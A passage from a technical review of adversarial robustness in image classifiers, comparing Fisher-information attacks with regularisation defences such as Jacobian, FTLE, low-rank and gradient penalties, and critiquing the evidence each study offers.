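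They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels. It learned 89.5 per cent of the labels but classified only 10.6 per cent of the test images correctly, which is chance level. No comparable peak formed, even though this network also had to draw boundaries between its training images. Fitting labels therefore doesn't automatically produce the peak.

The study provides little direct evidence about attacks because its steps go in random directions. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a typical random step has only about 1/388 of its length along any given direction, including the direction of the nearest boundary. The position of the peak therefore doesn't estimate the distance to the boundary, and an encoder with a late peak could still be vulnerable to a well-chosen change.

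### Attacks based on the Fisher information

An attacker can also look for the direction in which the output is most sensitive. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, measure the effect of a change $v$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after it. For a short change this is approximately

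$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+v)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top F(x)\, v,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information. Among all changes of a given length, the right-hand side is largest along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. The opposite direction gives the same value, so the attack takes whichever of the two increases the loss. Power iteration finds the eigenvector.

Zhao and colleagues propose the eigenvalues as a measure of local vulnerability, where larger values mean the network is easier to fool. For two classes, the only non-zero eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$, so it depends on both the network's confidence and the slope of the logit. Three logits with the same decision boundary give very different eigenvalues.

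| Logit | Probability of the predicted class at $x = 1$ | Largest eigenvalue at $x = 1$ | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1 |
| $3x$ | 0.953 | 0.407 | 1 |
| $10x$ | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 1 |

The eigenvalue first rises and then falls by a factor of about 90, but the classifier is equally easy to fool in all three cases. Eigenvalues are therefore not a safe way to compare the robustness of two networks. Within each network, though, the eigenvalue decreases steadily with distance from the boundary, so it ranks the inputs correctly. Zhao and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples, which makes sense if many of them lie just across a boundary, where the output is still changing quickly.

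Moving an image in the direction to which the network is most sensitive can leave it in the same class. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) trained a small network on the XOR task, in which opposite corners of a square share a label. Near the centre of the square, a straight step in the most sensitive direction often ended in the region of the opposite corner, which has the same label.

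They therefore split the attack into two steps and recomputed the direction after the first, so that the attack could follow a bend in the sensitive direction. In the XOR experiment, the first step used 60 per cent of the allowed length. The two-step attack fooled the network more often than a single step of the same total length, and the advantage was largest near the centre.

On MNIST, the second step made little difference for short changes to the input, because the sensitive direction hardly turned over such a distance. At intermediate lengths, the two-step attack fooled the network noticeably more often. For the longest changes, up to a length of 10, Tron and colleagues conclude that the network is too nonlinear for either approximation to hold.

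## Intervention experiments: training networks to stretch less or elsewhere

Comparing networks that differ in their stretching can't show whether stretching affects robustness, because the networks usually differ in other ways too. Changing the stretching deliberately and measuring robustness afterward is a better test. Researchers usually do this by adding a penalty on stretching to the training loss. A network can lower the penalty by moving its decision boundary away from the data, or by keeping the boundary in place and changing only how steeply its output rises across it. Only moving the boundary makes the network more robust, so a useful test has to show that the boundary moved.

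### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli wanted every element of the Jacobian to be small at the data, but penalising the Jacobian directly took too much memory in large networks. They instead penalised each unit according to how far its input $h$ was from the nearest flat part of its activation function:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i c(h_{\ell,i}).$$

For a ReLU unit, $c(h) = \max(0, h)$, so the penalty pushes the unit towards switching off. A sigmoid unit is never completely flat, so they used its slope as $c$. They had to raise the weight $\lambda$ gradually from zero during training.

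The penalty flattened the interiors of the classes and sharpened the peaks between them. It lowered accuracy on unchanged digits by 0.6 percentage points with sigmoid units and 2.9 with ReLU units, but barely affected accuracy in a convolutional network. The saturated networks seemed very robust, but Brendel and Bethge easily fooled their own versions of these networks after stabilising the gradients.

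Under that attack, the saturated networks had an accuracy of 1.7 per cent with sigmoid units and 8.4 per cent with ReLU units, compared with 2.5 and 0.2 per cent respectively for the ordinary networks. Saturation had therefore changed the stretching drastically but the vulnerability very little. Brendel and Bethge also varied the steepness of the sigmoid units they used to compute the gradient. Below a thousandth of the original steepness, the attack was highly successful. As the steepness increased, more gradients became exactly zero and the attack succeeded less often.

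### Concentrating hidden stretching at the boundary

The fine-tuning method of Panahi and colleagues also sharpens the ridge, but at the last hidden layer. It treats stretching that the output uses differently from stretching that the output ignores. Let $d$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest boundary point $x_0$, let $u$ be the used stretching, and let $J_\perp$ be the part of the hidden layer's Jacobian that the output ignores. The method penalises two quantities:

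$$r_{\text{used}} = \frac{\max\{0,\ \kappa d^2 + \ln(u(x)/u(x_0))\}}{\kappa d^2}, \qquad r_{\text{ignored}} = \frac{\lVert J_\perp(x) \rVert_F^2}{d^2\, u(x)^2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the value they chose, $r_{\text{used}}$ is zero at a distance of 1 if the used stretching there is at least 10 per cent lower than on the boundary. The $d^2$ in the denominator of $r_{\text{ignored}}$ makes ignored stretching most costly close to the boundary. A further term keeps the logits near their values before fine-tuning.

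Panahi and colleagues first trained a network with four hidden layers of four units each to separate two interleaved crescents, a standard test problem called two moons. They then trained two copies of it for another 1,000 passes, one with cross-entropy alone and the other with the extra terms added.

| | Cross-entropy alone | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Test points stretched more than their nearest boundary point | 19.20% | 0.12% |
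| The same, for points on lines perpendicular to the boundary | 44.0% | 0.70% |
| Accuracy | 96.94% | 96.96% |
| Median linear estimate of boundary distance | 0.95 | 2.18 |

The method therefore produced an almost perfect ridge without reducing accuracy. The penalty on used stretching stayed at zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so the ridge must have come mainly from removing stretching that did not affect the output. Panahi and colleagues report no running times. Both penalties require finding the nearest boundary point for every input they cover, which is easy in two dimensions but laborious for images.

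They conclude that robustness improved, but they neither attacked the network nor measured its boundary distances. The last row of the table is the logit divided by its slope, and a ridge on the boundary makes this estimate of the distance too large. That seems to have happened here. In the usual two-moons coordinates, and without the added noise, no point on one crescent is more than about 1.1 from the other crescent. A line between two correctly classified points on different crescents must cross the boundary, so the true distance should be below 1.1 for most points. The median estimate after fine-tuning is twice that. The term that preserves the logits also tends to hold the boundary in place, which makes a real gain unlikely.

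Removing ignored stretching could still help if the output weights change later. In the earlier counterexample with two tanh units, giving the ignored unit a weight of 0.1 would raise the logit's slope from 0.42 to 0.62 at distance 1 inside the class, but by only 0.014 on the boundary. A network without ignored stretching is less sensitive to such weight changes, which is different from being robust to input changes.

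### Suppressing the ridge in neural ODEs

In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer try to remove the ridge instead. In a neural ODE, the input is the starting point of a continuous flow that runs from time 0 to time $T$, here 10, and a final linear layer classifies the end point. Kuehn and Wöhrer add this penalty to the squared error:

$$\frac{\gamma}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\{\lambda_1([0, T_1], x_i),\ \delta\},$$

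where $\lambda_1([0, T_1], x_i)$ is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) of input $x_i$ over the first $T_1$ units of time, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Exponents below $\delta = 0.05$ add only a constant, so they have no effect on training. With $T_1 = 2$, the penalty stops acting on an input once no direction grows by more than about 10.5 per cent in that time.

The penalty was tested on the two moons dataset with two networks, each using a different kind of flow. Applying it over the whole interval lowered the first network's exponents almost equally everywhere, but the classification map stayed nearly the same because the final layer compensated for the weaker flow. The second network's boundary also changed little, and its training became slower.

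Penalising only the early part of the flow had more effect. Kuehn and Wöhrer chose this part because the exponents are largest there and because the early flow does most of the straightening of the curved border between the crescents. The ridge in the middle of the map disappeared in the first network, with $T_1 = 2$, and blurred in the second, with $T_1 = 6$. In both, the band of inputs to which the network gives a probability between 40 and 60 per cent widened. Kuehn and Wöhrer report that the networks still separated the classes, but give no accuracy figures.

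The early penalty also takes less computation. Its gradient requires differentiating twice through the penalised part of the flow, and the computation grows with the square of $T_1$. This term therefore takes about a twenty-fifth as much computation at $T_1 = 2$ as at $T_1 = 10$. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave image classifiers to future work.

Kuehn and Wöhrer say the method improves adversarial robustness, but they infer this from the maps and don't report any attacks or boundary distances. A wider band of uncertainty can reduce confident mistakes and make some adversarial examples easier to detect, but it doesn't by itself increase how much an input must change to alter the predicted class.

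### Why both methods can appear to work

One method sharpens the ridge and the other removes it, yet both studies report better robustness on two moons. They used different indicators, which can rank the two methods in opposite order. The table illustrates this with three logits that share a decision boundary at $x = 0$. The band is again the set of inputs with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent.

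| Logit | Slope on the boundary | Distance from the boundary to the edge of the band | Linear estimate at $x = 1$ | True distance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | 0 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 1 |
| $x$ | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tanh(3x)$ | 3 | 0.14 | 34 | 1 |

Flattening the logit at the boundary widens the uncertain band but shortens the linear estimate of distance to the boundary, while sharpening it narrows the band and lengthens the estimate. Each study therefore relied on an indicator that its own method can improve without moving the boundary. The true distances in both sets of trained networks would be easy to measure in two dimensions.

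The methods are at least partly compatible. Kuehn and Wöhrer reduce the height of the ridge of stretching at the boundary, while Panahi and colleagues increase its contrast with the surroundings, mostly by compressing directions that don't affect the output. A network could have low stretching everywhere and still stretch most at the boundary.

### Penalising the directions a network amplifies most

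Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, penalise a few sensitive directions and test the result with AutoAttack. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU layer sets the negative entries of its input $z$ to zero, which has the same effect as multiplying $z$ by $I - vv^\top$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the negative part of $z$. For $z = (3, -4)$, $v$ is $(0, -1)$ and the output is $(3, 0)$.

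Multiplying out all the layers splits the network into a part that is the same for every input and a correction that depends on the input. The correction responds to at most one input direction per ReLU layer. Johnson and Rim used a convolutional digit classifier that has seven such layers once its pooling steps are rewritten as ReLU layers, so the correction responds to at most seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

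They tested whether adversarial changes lie along these directions by attacking the ordinary network with changes up to a tenth as long as the image. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01 per cent of the test images. Removing the seven directions from the changes it had found reduced the success rate to 9.20 per cent, so about two thirds of the attacks no longer worked. Removing seven random directions reduced the rate only to 25.42 per cent.

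Removing the seven directions undid two thirds of the attacks, but this does not mean that two thirds of each change lay in those directions. Seven random directions make up less than 1 per cent of the input space, yet removing them undid 9 per cent of the attacks. Many of the adversarial images were probably only just across the boundary, so a small correction could bring them back. Steps along the seven directions alone, up to three times as long as AutoAttack's limit, fooled the network on only 7.79 per cent of images, compared with 1.88 per cent for random directions.

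For the penalty, Johnson and Rim take the part of $z$ that the ReLU at layer $\ell$ removes and pass it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. This gives a shift $\phi_\ell$ in the logits. They then add

$$\sum_\ell \mathcal{L}\big(f(x) + \gamma\, \phi_\ell(x),\ \text{current prediction}\big)$$

to the loss, where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is a random number between −1 and 1. The term is large if the shift would change the predicted class. Rescaling the output weights can't prevent that, because it changes the logits and the shift by the same factor. The FTLE penalty lacked this safeguard.

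The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with two networks that Johnson and Rim trained on adversarial examples from projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Length of the change, relative to the image | Ordinary training | Low-rank penalty | Adversarial training, 3 steps | Adversarial training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
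| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The penalty made the network much harder to fool without reducing its accuracy on unaltered inputs. One pass through the data took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, 110.5 with 40-step adversarial training and an estimated 13.4 with three-step adversarial training. Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step training for changes up to a relative length of 0.02, but even the ordinary network loses less than one percentage point of accuracy at that length, so the methods have little room to differ. Three-step training takes about as long as the penalty and is clearly better against larger changes.

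Gradient masking probably does not explain the gain. Adversarial examples made for other networks fooled the penalised network less often than examples made for it directly, whereas masking often produces the opposite result. However, the experiment used only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim trained the penalised network from 25 starting points and kept the one that performed best on validation data.

The result also doesn't show what happened to the ridge, because they did not measure stretching at the boundary. As they point out, the seven directions do not depend on the label. The network amplifies changes along these directions, which only roughly match the directions in which the boundary is closest.

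### Gradient, curvature and Fisher penalties

Older methods penalize the derivatives at the training inputs. A Jacobian penalty reduces the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values, and an input-gradient penalty reduces the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels. Johnson and Rim note that these methods require somewhat less computation than multi-step adversarial training, but still need more derivatives than ordinary training.

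For a long time, gradient penalties did poorly on large data sets. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports much better results on ImageNet with a vision transformer. The method penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient and trains only on unchanged images. The attack radius below is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

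| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| AutoAttack, radius 1/255 | 0% | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| AutoAttack, radius 2/255 | 0% | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| AutoAttack, radius 4/255 | 0% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| Seconds per batch | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.94 |

This experiment is the strongest evidence that reducing sensitivity at the data can move the boundary away from it. Training used no adversarial examples, but the network reached 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the largest radius, with 63 per cent of the computation. Both methods lowered ordinary accuracy by more than six percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether the ridge at the boundary became higher or lower.

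The penalty's effect depended heavily on the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, ordinary accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved. With smooth GELU units, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. A plausible reason is that a ReLU network has a constant slope within each linear region. Moving a region's border does not change the slope at an image until the border reaches it, so the penalty cannot guide training away from a steep region just beyond the border.

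Small gradients do not prove that a network is robust. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a ten-step PGD attack left 0.25 per cent of the images correctly classified. The gradient at these images had an average size of 0.03, compared with about 3,000 at images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack nevertheless reduced the network's accuracy to zero. PGD had probably failed on the remaining images because it had almost no gradient to follow.

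A curvature penalty addresses this problem by limiting how quickly the gradient changes near an input. If the logit $z$ has slope $g$ at the input and its second derivative never exceeds $c$ on the way to the boundary, the boundary distance $D$ must satisfy

$$|z| \leq gD + \tfrac{1}{2} c D^2.$$

For $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, the curvature bound $c$ is about 6.9, which guarantees a distance to the boundary of at least 0.53, about half the true distance. But the guarantee depends on the curvature along the whole path, so a penalty that measures curvature only very close to the image could miss a ridge further away.

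In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, Shen, Peng and colleagues (2019) instead penalise the trace of the Fisher information matrix of the output probabilities. They use the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, because the largest eigenvalue can't exceed it. They report that attacks succeeded less often and that ordinary accuracy held up.

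A bound in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) helps to show where such a penalty acts:

$$\lambda_{\max}(F) \leq 2 \max_k p_k(1 - p_k)\, \lVert J \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $\lVert J \rVert$ its largest singular value. With two classes, the factor before $\lVert J \rVert^2$ is 0.5 on the boundary but only 0.002 where the network is 99.9 per cent confident. The penalty therefore acts mostly on uncertain inputs, which tend to lie near the boundary. A network can also reduce it by becoming more confident without moving its boundary, as in the earlier comparison of the logits $3x$ and $10x$. More recently, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) has used Fisher information within adversarial training rather than as a replacement for it.

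In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) describe adversarial training as still one of the most effective defences. They varied how sharply the activation function bends and trained networks adversarially on small colour photographs. Across two architectures and three versions of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. However, they trained each setting only once.

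This result does not show that a particular amount of bending in the network's output is best for robustness. One of the activation functions is $x/(1 + e^{-\alpha x})$, where $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. A network can reproduce the effect of any $\alpha$ by multiplying the weights and bias before the unit by one factor and dividing the weights after it by the same factor. The networks could therefore represent the same functions at every $\alpha$, so the difference in robustness must come from which function training found.
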